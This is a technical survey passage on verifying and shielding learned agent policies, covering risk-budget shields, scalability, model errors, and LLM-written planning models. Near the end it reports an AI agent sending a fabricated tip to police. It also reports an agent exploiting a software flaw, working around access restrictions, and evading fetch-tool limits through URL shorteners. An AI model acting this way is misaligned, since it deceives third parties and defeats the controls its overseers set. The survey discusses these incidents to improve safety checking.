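Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield that starts with only the safest actions and gradually permits more. After each episode, it checks each choice the agent proposed and permits it if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, the first harmful action the agent proposes reaches the limit on its own, so the shield always blocks the other harmful action from then on.

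The shields were tested on simulated agents, including drones that must avoid crashes. The table compares the proposed shield with the zero-risk shield and with one that allows a fixed amount of extra risk per decision.

| Agent and limit on failure | Failure without a shield | Zero-risk shield: actions permitted | Fixed extra risk: failure / actions permitted | Gradual shield: failure / actions permitted |
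|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking drone, 20% | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Cautious drone, 1% | 1.4% | 55% | 0.2% / 73% | 0.9% / 81% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% |
| Slippery corridor, 5% | 12.5% | 2% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% |

The shield with a fixed extra risk often either had no effect or was as strict as the zero-risk shield. The gradual shield usually permitted more than the zero-risk shield while staying within the limit, but in the corridor it could permit nothing extra until the limit rose to 10%.

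### Giving the agent a risk budget

A shield can avoid the two-room problem if the agent has to declare in advance how it will distribute its risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a budget, which is the probability of failure it may still incur. For every action, the agent assigns a new budget to each possible outcome, and the average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. In the two-room example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to room A and 0 to room B, and the shield would then permit the harmful action in room A and block the one in room B.

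Suppose the truck is at (4, 2) with a budget of 15%, and surges have a probability of 10%. After a surge, failure is certain, so that outcome needs a budget of 1. If x is the budget without a surge, going faster requires

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x ≤ 0.15.

The shield permits the action, but x can be at most about 5.6%. With a budget of 5%, it would block the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed their shield for environments where the probabilities are unknown. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and assume the worst value in it. Shields they built for comparison from single best estimates often broke the safety limit when there were few or moderately many samples. The cautious shields kept to the limit but earned less reward until they had more data. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to construct a shield. They checked each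 trained agent on only 15 episodes, so the evidence for small risks comes mainly from the proof, which holds with 95% confidence.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent trains. They assume the possible transitions are known, and one problem they study is when to recompute the shield.

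### How much time the shield has to decide

A shield computed in advance is fast at run time. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, the zero-risk shield handled at least 2,200 decisions per second, with simulation time included. The gradual shield, which also has to update itself, handled at least 700. The preparation took under a second, but the largest model had only about 87,000 states.

If there are too many states to analyse beforehand, the shield can limit its analysis to those the agent might reach soon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this analysis between decisions, which suits agents that can wait for it to finish. Other shields simulate future steps. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier shield for Atari games that calls the game simulator, which takes a lot of computation even when the shield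 looks only five steps ahead. Another shield replaces the simulator with a learned model of the environment and can look 15 steps ahead.

A shield that looks too few steps ahead can permit a dangerous action. At (1, 2), going faster may take the truck to (5, 4), where braking only delays the failure until three steps later. A shield that checks three steps, counting the decision to go faster as the first, finds no failure and permits the action. The shield could instead require that the truck be able to stop within those three steps. This would be safe, but it would also reject (0, 5), a safe state from which the truck needs five steps to stop.

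### Choosing a good replacement

When a shield blocks an action, either the shield or the agent has to choose another. For the truck at (4, 2), both "hold" and "slower" are safe. If the original policy then takes over again, the truck stops at position 7 after "hold" and at position 5 after "slower". Many shields don't account for such differences and pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback controller. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) warns that an agent may oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck there if its shield steps in only at the last moment.

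The shield checks whether the policy would leave the safe set within the next N steps. If so, it simulates possible continuations, corrects every unsafe action in them, and uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's action values. The agent then uses these values to choose an action, and a final check ensures that the action is safe. A larger N helps the agent plan around obstacles but takes more computation. In grid environments, even short horizons could be enough to find the best path, and the agent adapted to changes in the environment without further training. The method assumes that someone has already supplied the safe set and a fallback controller.

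### When no safe action remains

An agent that starts in a safe state and obeys a zero-risk shield always has a permitted action, provided the model is correct. But someone may switch on the shield too late, or something may happen that the model does not include. At (8, 4), the rule blocks all three of the truck's actions, but the truck must take one of them.

A worst-case analysis gives no reason to prefer one action there, because it assigns every action the value 1. Probabilities can help in other unsafe states. For example, if the brakes sometimes fail, braking may still be far less risky than accelerating. The shield of Jansen and colleagues always permits the action with the lowest probability of failure, even if that probability is high. The shields of Heck and colleagues likewise fall back on the safest actions when they reject a choice.

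A shield's interventions can also help repair the policy. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) pairs a learned policy with a safety controller and uses the controller's corrections as training examples. If the controller no longer intervenes after retraining, the policy is probably safe in the situations it encounters. Otherwise the repair is incomplete, and the controller has to stay in place.

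## How large a problem can these methods handle?

The repair loop of Cascioli and colleagues ended with a proof that the policy was safe for three versions of the truck-on-a-line benchmark. When both size settings were doubled, from 15 and 10 to 30 and 20, the verifier ran out of time or memory on all three versions. Two of the policies for these larger versions could still fail from some start states, so they could not have been proved safe. The third did not fail from any of the 10,000 start states tested, but the verifier could not determine whether it was safe.

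A problem can grow in several ways:

- More state variables mean more states. Each extra variable with 70 possible values multiplies their number by 70.
- More outcomes per action mean more possible runs. If the truck may or may not surge at each of 20 steps, there are about a million runs. Many of them pass through the same states, so this matters less to a method that stores the states it has examined.
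- Longer runs mean more steps to follow.
- A larger policy takes longer to run, and usually much longer to analyse.
- More objects in the world, such as blocks or packages, usually mean more variables and more actions at once.

A search with many steps can still finish quickly. For the four-block policies, Schubert and Höller's incremental BDD search took 124 to 166 steps but finished within 4 seconds. The eight-block proof described earlier took about half as many steps but far more time.

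Adding objects to a planning problem can increase analysis time more than adding neurons to the policy network. Vinzent and Hoffmann report times for predicate abstraction, without applicability filtering, on one family of Blocksworld policies. For networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the proof took 5 seconds with four blocks, 98 seconds with six and 7,918 seconds with eight. Widening the layers to 64 neurons raised the four-block time only to 14 seconds and the six-block time to 613 seconds. With eight blocks, the analysis reached no verdict for the networks with 32 or 64 neurons per layer. A wider network can also take less time. With six blocks, the proof for 32 neurons per layer took 68 seconds, less than for 16, probably because the two policies behave differently.

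### What the worst-case results predict

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory the hardest cases need as the description of the problem gets longer. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Three results apply here:

- Classical planning is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists, although the plan itself may have exponentially many steps.
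- Planning for all outcomes is complete for exponential time. The solver has to beat an opponent who picks the outcomes, and no algorithm can do this in polynomial time on every task.
- Verifying a ReLU network, which is built from the neurons described earlier that output either their input or 0, is NP-complete. Checking a given bad input is quick, but finding one may require going through many combinations of active and inactive neurons.

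The first result applies to deciding whether a given policy can fail, because a search for a failing run picks outcomes the way a planner picks actions. The second applies to deciding whether a failure was avoidable, so in theory that problem is at least as hard as the first. In the experiments, though, Schmalz and Jain's searches were usually much faster than proofs that a policy was safe, even on larger tasks.

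The theory does not rule this out, because it describes only the hardest tasks of each size. It also does not predict how long a task of a particular size will take. Cascioli and colleagues point out that fault analysis, repair and verification can each take exponential time, yet their repairs were usually quick. The theory does predict that no improved solver will be fast on every task. A method that succeeds on large tasks must be exploiting some feature of them, such as a short loop that keeps the agent safe, and it may fail on tasks of the same size that lack that feature.

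### The sizes reached so far

The table shows some of the largest cases. Most of these experiments describe a task by its number of objects instead of its number of variables.

| Method | State variables or objects | Policy size | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (Jain and colleagues) | 8 blocks | Hidden layers of up to 256 neurons | 1,000 runs instead of a time limit |
| State-safety search (Schmalz and Jain) | 80 variables with values up to 70 | Two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 15 minutes |
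| Predicate abstraction (Vinzent and Hoffmann) | 8 blocks | Two hidden layers of 16 neurons | 12 hours |
| Predicate abstraction (Vinzent and Hoffmann) | 6 blocks | Two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 12 hours |
| BDD search (Schubert and Höller) | 8 blocks | 30 trees with a depth of up to 15 | 12 hours |

A network with 80 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 20 actions has about 10,600 parameters. Today's language models have many billions. A model with 10 billion parameters is about a million times as large, so even if verification time grew only in proportion to size, an analysis that takes one minute for the small network would take almost two years.

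Network architecture can also be an obstacle, as well as size. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names language models as a case where it is unclear how to apply formal verification at all. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives two reasons why transformers, the networks behind these models, remain an open problem. Verification tools mostly rely on a network being made of linear pieces, as ReLU networks are, but the transformer's attention mechanism is not. Transformers also base their decisions on histories of varying length, while most tools analyse a single input of fixed size.

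### Running the policy or analysing its weights

Fuzzing, sampling, shields, and test oracles that look for a better plan require only the action the policy picks in a given state, so a larger network affects them only by making each call slower. Suppose a tester simulates 3,000 runs of 20 decisions each, for a total of 60,000 calls. These take two minutes at 2 milliseconds per call and about 17 hours at one second per call. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) treats the policy as a black box partly because a network may have millions of parameters, which can make analyzing its internals overwhelming.

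State-safety search depends even less on the tested policy. It checks whether any safe policy exists, and uses the tested one at most to decide which actions to try first. The 64-neuron layers in the table therefore don't indicate its limits. A tester could use it to judge the failures of a policy of any size, as long as the task itself was manageable.

A proof that a policy never fails usually has to cover states where nobody has run the policy. With a black-box policy, this would require running it in every state. Schubert and Höller's method instead uses the structure of the decision trees, and predicate abstraction gives the solver the network's weights. Vinzent and colleagues explain that encoding the weights adds an either-or condition for every neuron, so the size of the network affects every query.

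An exception is a policy that can reach only a limited number of states. A program can call the policy once in each state and obtain a complete proof without analyzing the network's internals, as in the Markov chains of Gross and Spieker. A very large network may therefore be easier to verify than a small one if its policy can reach fewer states.

A method can need a network's weights without needing a model of how the environment responds. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes one such method, which computes a network's possible outputs over whole ranges of inputs. Statistical model checking needs a model of the environment but not the weights.

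### Why a proof does not carry over to a larger task

Suppose the truck never surges, starts at rest at position 0, and follows a rule that works for any track length: accelerate in the first half, then brake.

| Last permitted position | Truck brakes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | position 6 at speed 3 | stops at 9 |
| 14 | position 10 at speed 4 | fails at 15 |
| 20 | position 10 at speed 4 | stops at 16 |
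| 22 | position 15 at speed 5 | fails at 24 |

A proof that the rule works on the track that ends at 10 doesn't establish whether it works on the track that ends at 14. Adding a proof for the track that ends at 20 doesn't help, because the rule fails again on the track that ends at 22.

The networks in most of these experiments have a fixed number of inputs, so for a larger task the designer has to train a new network and verify it from scratch. Architectures such as ASNets can apply one policy to tasks of different sizes, but a proof by search would still cover only the states of the task that was searched. Even within one task, Vinzent and colleagues have to repeat their analysis if the permitted start states change.

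A proof for all sizes has to treat the length of the track as an unknown, which is possible for the truck. Let L be the last permitted position and D the position where the truck would stop under constant braking. Suppose the policy accelerates only if D would stay at or below L even after a surge, and otherwise brakes, which leaves D unchanged. Then if D starts at or below L, it never exceeds L, whatever L is. But this argument relies on a formula that a person worked out from the truck's physics, while the searches described here work with a fixed list of variables and fixed ranges.

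### Why decision diagrams cope forwards but not backwards

BDDs can represent an enormous set of states in a few nodes, yet they exhausted the memory in Schmalz and Jain's backward search. The size of a BDD depends less on the number of states than on how the variables constrain one another. For example, a diagram for the condition that two 20-bit numbers are equal needs about 60 decision nodes if it reads the numbers in parallel, one bit from each at a time. If it reads the whole first number before the second, it needs over a million, because it needs a separate node for each possible value of the first number. A good reading order solves the problem for one pair of variables, but there may be no good order for a set that links many variables in different ways.

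Working backwards creates such links. The truck's failure condition, p ≥ 11, involves only its position. While still on the track, the truck must fail within one step if p + v ≥ 12, and within two steps if p + v ≥ 12 or p + 2v ≥ 14. These conditions depend on speed as well as position. With more variables, the conditions become more complicated, especially since a state is unsafe only if every action has a bad outcome, so the diagram has to combine the conditions for all the actions.

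Working forwards under a fixed policy avoids much of this, because each state has only one action to follow. Schubert and Höller's search could continue for more than 150 steps, whereas the backward search failed after a few. But the two experiments used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. A policy that visits many unrelated states could also make the forward diagrams too large.

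### How the planning methods compare with other approaches

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether their guarantees are absolute or probabilistic, how strong they are, and whether they cover one decision or a whole run. In these terms, predicate abstraction and forward BDD search give absolute guarantees for whole runs.

Most of the tools in the survey check single decisions. For example, they can prove that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never selects "forward", even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. These are the most mature tools, and those that compute bounds on the network's outputs generally scale better than exact solvers.

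A program can cover a whole run by computing bounds on the states that the policy can reach after each step. These bounds tend to become looser as the run gets longer. Suppose the truck follows the careful policy from the hand proof and starts anywhere on the track at speed 0 or 1. After one step, its position is between 1 and 10 and its speed is between 0 and 3. If the program stores only these ranges, it has to allow for position 10 at speed 3, a state from which the truck would fail but which the policy can never reach. Splitting the ranges into smaller regions removes this false alarm but takes more computation.

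Another approach is to find a certificate, a function of the state that proves safety if its value never crosses a threshold. For the truck, D is the certificate. Certificates can cover runs of any length in continuous environments, where listing states is impossible. If nobody can write one down, a second network can learn it, but Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of verification instead of removing it, because someone then has to verify the second network.

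Another group of methods maps all the inputs for which a network picks an unsafe action. Doing this exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. In one aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method based on sampling found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, warn that the growing complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them. Their survey divides verification into four families: abstractions of the environment, reachability analysis, certificates, and run-time monitoring together with the search for counterexamples. Predicate abstraction belongs to the first family, and fuzzing and shields belong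 to the last.

It is hard to say whether the planning methods scale better or worse than their competitors. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues compare running times only for tools that analyse single decisions, and they note that no standard benchmarks exist for methods that cover whole runs.

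## Where does the model come from, and what if it is wrong?

The results so far depend on a model of the environment and a failure condition that somebody wrote. A small error in the model can invalidate a proof. For example, the earlier proof that the careful truck policy is safe assumes that going faster adds 1 or 2 to the speed. If the real truck occasionally gains 3, then going faster at (4, 1), as this policy does, can take it to (8, 4). The policy then brakes, but the truck still passes the limit and fails at (11, 3). Failure is now possible from 9 of the 22 start states that the proof covers.

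A shield built from the same model would not help. It permits "faster" at (4, 1) because the truck could still stop after either outcome in the model.

The opposite error, an outcome in the model that can't really occur, leads to false alarms instead. How much an error matters therefore depends on the verdict:

| Verdict | What must be true of the model |
|---|---|
| This run fails | Every outcome on the run can really occur |
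| The policy never fails | It includes every outcome that can occur under the policy |
| The failure was avoidable | The better policy's actions are really available, and the model includes all their outcomes |
| The failure was unavoidable | It includes every available action, and the bad outcomes in the proof can really occur |

A tester can check a failing run by replaying it on the real system, but a proof is harder to check because an outcome missing from the model may be too rare to appear in any trial.

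### Handwritten models and simulators

People wrote most of the models in this research by hand, in PDDL or JANI. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) calls writing models by hand notoriously hard, and *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) calls it complicated and error-prone. Researchers have also studied how to correct flawed models. For example, *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites a survey of model repair and a method that corrects models using counterexample plans.

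The planning experiments in the earlier sections provide little evidence about errors in the model, because in most of them the written model was also the policy's environment. For example, a truck in a benchmark behaves exactly as its JANI file specifies.

A simulator can replace a written model, and developers often already have one for design and testing. But many simulators return one random outcome at a time instead of listing all the possible ones. If a surge of 3 occurs once in 1,000 accelerations, 100 trials of "faster" at (4, 1) have a 90% chance of missing it. Simulators can also contain errors, and *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) warns that an agent may earn high rewards by exploiting details of the simulator that its developers use for both training and validation. In a test on the same simulator, this would look like good performance.

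### Models learned from recordings

A program can also learn a model of actions from traces, which are recordings of states and actions. Many learning methods produce models that permit actions in states where they don't work. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) introduced a method that avoids this, and Juba, Le and Stern later extended it. The method learns a safe action model, which means that any action the model permits in a state is applicable there and has exactly the predicted result.

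The program starts with the most cautious assumption, that every possible fact is a precondition of every action and that no action has any effect. It then applies two rules to each recorded step:

- If a fact was false before the action, it cannot be a precondition, so the program removes it.
- If a fact became true during the action, it must be an effect, so the program adds it.

Suppose the first recording shows the dock robot taking container A at dock 1 while container B is at dock 3. This recording alone doesn't show whether B's position matters, so the program permits taking A only when B is at dock 3. If a second recording shows the robot taking A while B is elsewhere, the program drops this condition. It keeps the requirement that the robot be carrying nothing, because that holds in every recording.

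The 2017 method learns about each combination of container and dock separately. The 2021 version learns one rule that covers all containers and docks, so the number of recorded traces it needs doesn't depend on the number of objects. In 12 domains from planning competitions, it learned the true model from at most two traces.

Later work applies the approach to more kinds of tasks. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose effects depend on the state, and *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) covers numeric variables such as position and speed. The basic numeric method does not permit an action until it has enough independent examples of it, while an improved version can permit an action after one observation.

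The 2021 method's guarantee assumes that every action has exactly one result and that the recordings show the complete state. The truck violates the first assumption. If its recordings contain only ordinary accelerations, a program that assumes one result per action will learn that "faster" always adds 1 to the speed, and its model will contain no surges.

Even when the assumptions hold, a safe action model supports only some of the verdicts in the table. If a planner finds a way to avoid a crash in this model, the same plan will work in reality. But we can't use the model to prove that a policy never crashes, because the policy may take actions that are possible in reality but not yet permitted in the model.

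Aineto and Scala therefore learn an optimistic model as well as a cautious one. The optimistic model permits an action unless the recordings, including those of failed attempts, rule it out. It is suitable for safety proofs because it contains every real transition, though it may also contain some that do not exist. With enough recordings, both models converge on the true one. However, this theory also assumes that each action has only one result.

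### Models written by language models

Language models can translate task descriptions into PDDL, and they have improved quickly. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 101 domains. Without a chance to correct its errors, the best model scored below 60% for both preconditions and effects on a measure that penalises missing and superfluous items. Most of the errors were omissions.

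By August 2026, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues had reported much better results in *PDDLCoder*, using a system in which a language model writes PDDL, runs a syntax checker and a planner, and revises its work. When they executed the resulting plans in a separate simulation of each task, the plans from the best of six language models worked for 95 of 106 problems (89.6%). Two earlier methods achieved at most 45.3% with the same language model. The choice of language model mattered greatly, since two of the six solved at most one problem each.

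In nine of the failed cases, the PDDL was valid and the planner found a plan, but the plan failed in the simulation. In a task about moving rings between pegs, for example, language models often left out the rule that a robot cannot take a ring from under another. PDDLCoder uses a second language-model component to look for impossible steps in the plan. Without this component, the number of plans that failed in the simulation rose from 9 to 28.

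*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reported an even higher success rate in November. The system solved an average of 95% of the problems in ten domains with one language model and 93% with another. When the same language models wrote the PDDL in a single attempt, the averages were 53% and 71%. But a problem counted as solved if the planner found a plan that worked in the generated model, even if the plan would fail in reality. A missing precondition can therefore raise the score by making the problem easier.

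Liu and colleagues also compared the generated models with the originals and found that the generated ones contained, on average, 97% to 99% of the true preconditions and effects. In Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, one language model missed about eight of the 109 preconditions and effects and solved only a third of the problems.

A single omission may make a safety proof fail, and automatic checks do not reliably find omissions. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) notes that planners and validators check only whether the PDDL can be executed, while a language model acting as critic can miss errors and report false ones. When Hu and colleagues asked people and a language model to find errors in generated PDDL, agreement between the people and the model was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither of the two 2026 systems used the strongest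 language models available that year, so better results are probably possible. But both evaluations covered only deterministic tasks, so they don't show whether language models would include a rare outcome such as the truck's surge.

### Why search finds the errors in a neural world model

A neural world model is a network trained to predict what follows from a sequence of actions. It needs no list of preconditions and effects, and it can learn directly from images. A planner can use it to compare many action sequences and pick the one with the best predicted result.

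Searching for the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to find the model's errors. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that would all fail, and the model wrongly predicts success for ten of them. A randomly chosen plan has a 1% chance of being one of these ten, but the search will pick one of them. A longer search considers more plans, so it has more chances to find such errors.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in three published world models. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial images, which are images optimised until a classifier mislabels them. One of the planners samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predictions, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times.

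The researchers executed the planner's current plan after every round. On a task called Wall, where an agent has to go through a door into another room, the plans worked for 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% with a budget of 60, even though the predicted results kept improving.

The study covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, so the researchers concluded that these planners needed repair. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%.

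In the Wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to wrong position labels in the training data. In the images, the agent moved twice as far as the stored positions indicated. The model learned a mixture of the two and underestimated how far an action would move the agent. Its average prediction error during validation was normal, so the usual quality check did not reveal the problem. The predicted result was also barely better than chance at telling adversarial plans from working ones.

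They also developed a way to repair the planner without changing the world model. A small additional network estimates which actions would have led from each predicted state to the next. If these estimates differ from the planned actions, the planner gives the plan a worse score. The table shows the effect on the Wall task after 30 rounds.

| Version | Plans that worked | Solved problems lost by the final plan |
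|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 52% |
| With the additional check | 76% | 10% |
| World model retrained on corrected data | 82% | 5% |

The check improved all seven planners that needed repair, although two of the improvements were not statistically significant. It did not significantly improve the other six. Replanning also helped. The unrepaired planner solved 88% of the Wall problems when it searched for only ten rounds and could make a second plan, but replanning cannot help if the first plan ends in a crash.

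These planners were looking for successful plans, but the same thing can happen in safety testing. If a search uses a learned model to look for failures, it may find crashes that can't happen, though replaying them outside the model would reveal the error. If it looks for a way to avoid a failure, it may find one that works only in the model, and the test oracle will then report an unavoidable failure as a bug.

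Rules about the environment can expose some errors in a learned model. Lam and colleagues examined an agent that plays a strategy game by searching a learned model of the game, in which a base's health can never increase. They checked 103,520 transitions the agent had predicted during one lost game, and 26,540 of them broke this rule for one of the opponent's bases. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents, so a high win rate does not show that the learned model is accurate.

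### Finding out what an agent can do

People who use an agent often did not build it and may not know exactly what its commands do. Siddharth Srivastava's group at Arizona State University has developed methods for finding out by experiment. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes a program that gives an agent instructions in a simulator and learns a planning model from the results.

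Testing every possible model would be infeasible. An action can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and can make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Excluding redundant combinations leaves seven possibilities for each pair of fact and action. Two actions and five facts therefore allow 7^10, or about 280 million, different models.

The program settles one detail at a time. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether a delivery robot can load a package that is in a different place from the truck. It proceeds as follows:

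1. Create two versions of the model that differ only in this detail.
2. Use a planner to find a sequence of actions for which the two versions predict different results. Here, a single attempt to load a distant package is enough.
3. Place the agent in the start state in the simulator, have it carry out the actions, and record how many steps it completes and the final state.
4. Reject the version whose prediction was wrong.

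The planner's goal in step 2 is to reach a state where the two versions differ, or where only one of them permits the next action. The models contain only a few details at first, so rejecting one also rules out every more detailed model built on it. If the agent can't complete the actions, the program looks for the missing precondition by changing one fact at a time.

The number of queries ranged from 17 for Gripper, which has three actions, to 535 for the card game Freecell, which has ten. Generating a query took less than 25 milliseconds on average in every domain except Freecell, where it took about 2 seconds. Verma and colleagues prove that the final model is functionally equivalent to the agent's own.

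The proof assumes that each action has a single result and that its preconditions and effects can be described as simple lists of facts. It also assumes that the user supplies the vocabulary and a way to tell from the simulator's state whether each fact is true, that the agent carries out the requested actions, and that the simulator is accurate. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) removes the single-result assumption by learning probabilities for several possible results, but a very rare result may still never occur during the queries.

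An agent can also change after someone has assessed it. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava address this in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022). In their example, a rover could collect a rock sample with its battery half full, but needs a full battery after an update. Their program compares recordings of the updated agent with the old model and queries the agent only about the details that may have changed. The table shows the average number of queries needed to reach the same accuracy after half of the model's details had changed.

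| Domain | Assessment from scratch | Update of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 40.0 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 115.0 | 27.0 |
| Rovers | 316.0 | 61.0 |

The shorter assessment is less complete because the program had only one recording of ten actions per domain, and it missed changes that the recording did not reveal. Lost abilities are especially hard to notice because an agent that can no longer do something may reach its goal another way. To find them, Nayyar and colleagues require the agent to use the shortest possible plan. If that plan is longer than the one the old model predicts, the agent has probably lost an ability.

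These methods show what an agent's actions do, but not which action the agent will choose. They can supply the planning task for a safety analysis, but a tester still has to run or analyse the policy to find its faults.

### What the failure condition leaves out

Even with a perfect model, someone has to define failure in terms of the model's variables. This can be difficult even for a simple rule. Suppose there is a pedestrian crossing at position 6, and the truck must not drive over it at a speed above 2. The obvious failure condition is

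p = 6 and v > 2.

From (1, 0), the careful policy never reaches such a state, so a verifier would prove it safe. But an ordinary surge at (4, 1) takes the truck to (7, 3), driving it over the crossing at speed 3. The condition does not cover this case because the model records the truck's position only at the end of each step. A correct condition would also need the previous position, which requires another variable.

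Lam and colleagues studied how well people write similar rules. After a 30-minute tutorial, seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course wrote rules about what the strategy-game agent should never predict. Of their 126 rules, 98 were correct, 12 described situations that were suspicious but possible, and 16 were wrong and would lead to false alarms.

Missing rules were probably a bigger problem. The valid and suspicious rules fell into 15 types, but the average participant covered only 6.7 of them. The participant with the most valid and suspicious rules wrote 41, mainly about whether a few quantities stayed within their limits, while another covered ten types with only 13 rules. Several people working separately may therefore produce a more complete list than one person who writes many rules. Participants also thought of some rules that they could describe in English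 but could not express in the system's rule language.

Language models may help with the translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six of them on informal goals written by video game testers. The results are relevant to failure conditions, which have the same form as goals. The remaining errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from the limits of the planning model. For example, if the planning model has no variable for pedestrians, no translation can produce a condition about them.

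An incomplete condition can also make a repair harmful. If there is a railway crossing at position 5, where the repaired truck policy may stop, the repair has replaced one failure with another. Neither fuzzing nor verification will detect the new failure until someone adds it to the condition.

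## Could planning help oversee agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model takes instructions in ordinary language and acts by calling tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or the controls of a robot. The truck has a fixed list of variables, three actions and a failure condition that fits on one line. Agents of this kind usually lack all three:

- The state consists of text, files and web pages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens.
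- The actions are open-ended. A single tool that runs shell commands allows more actions than anyone could write preconditions and effects for.
- The agent's choices depend on everything it has read so far. Two runs can reach the same web page and continue differently because of one sentence in an earlier email.
- Harm is rarely a simple condition on the state. Whether a message does damage may depend on whether it is true and who acts on it.

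Because the agent's choices depend on its history, the usual way of completing a safety proof no longer works. Schubert and Höller's search can stop once a further step reaches no new state. If the state has to include the agent's whole history, every step reaches new states, and the search ends only if the run's length is limited. History matters less when deciding whether a failure was avoidable, because that depends on what some policy could have done, not on how the tested agent chooses.

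### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip it had made up through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

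Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and the model's instructions. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Its instructions ruled out destructive submissions, purchases, logins, new accounts and the entry of personal data, but they did not forbid sending forms in general.

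A tester turning these instructions into a failure condition in advance would more likely have thought of deleted records than of an invented witness statement, though the statement is arguably destructive too. A verifier could then have classified this run as safe, even with a perfect model of the website. The three conditions in the table would have covered the tip.

| The agent fails if it… | What the model has to include | Weakness |
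|---|---|---|
| submits any form on a live website | The type of each browser action | Also forbids harmless forms, such as a site's search box |
| submits a form to the police, a court or an emergency service | Who receives each form | Misses a false report to a newspaper |
| states as fact something it has no grounds for | What the agent knows and what each sentence claims | Needs a judgement about text, probably from another language model |

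With either of the first two conditions, the rest of the model can be tiny. It needs three states for the form (empty, filled in or sent) and three actions for the agent (fill in the form, send it or leave the page). It needs no variables for the murder investigation, because a single irreversible action decides whether the agent fails. The agent can leave at any point before it sends the form, so every earlier state is safe. The failure was therefore avoidable, and the fault was the decision to send the form. An engineer might still prefer to change an earlier decision, since Claude would not have filled in the form if it had not chosen "send a tip" as an example task.

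The hard part was thinking of the condition beforehand. A search over start states could have helped. If one page in 10,000 has a form through which a false statement could do harm, a tester who draws pages at random needs about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including one. Building imitations of such pages produces relevant runs immediately, without involving a real police force. People who read those runs may also notice kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

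The false tip belongs to one of four categories of behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The last category shows how a rule can test the wrong variable, as the condition for the pedestrian crossing did. A guard that blocks requests to a list of forbidden sites would permit a shortened link, because its address is not on the list, and the link would then redirect the tool to a forbidden site. The rule has to apply to the address the tool finally reaches.

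### Language models as planners, programs as checkers

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with external checkers. The model generates a plan, the checkers test it, and the model revises it to fix the errors they find. The proposal came from a series of studies in which language models failed at simple planning tasks, so it uses them to generate ideas that more reliable checkers must verify.

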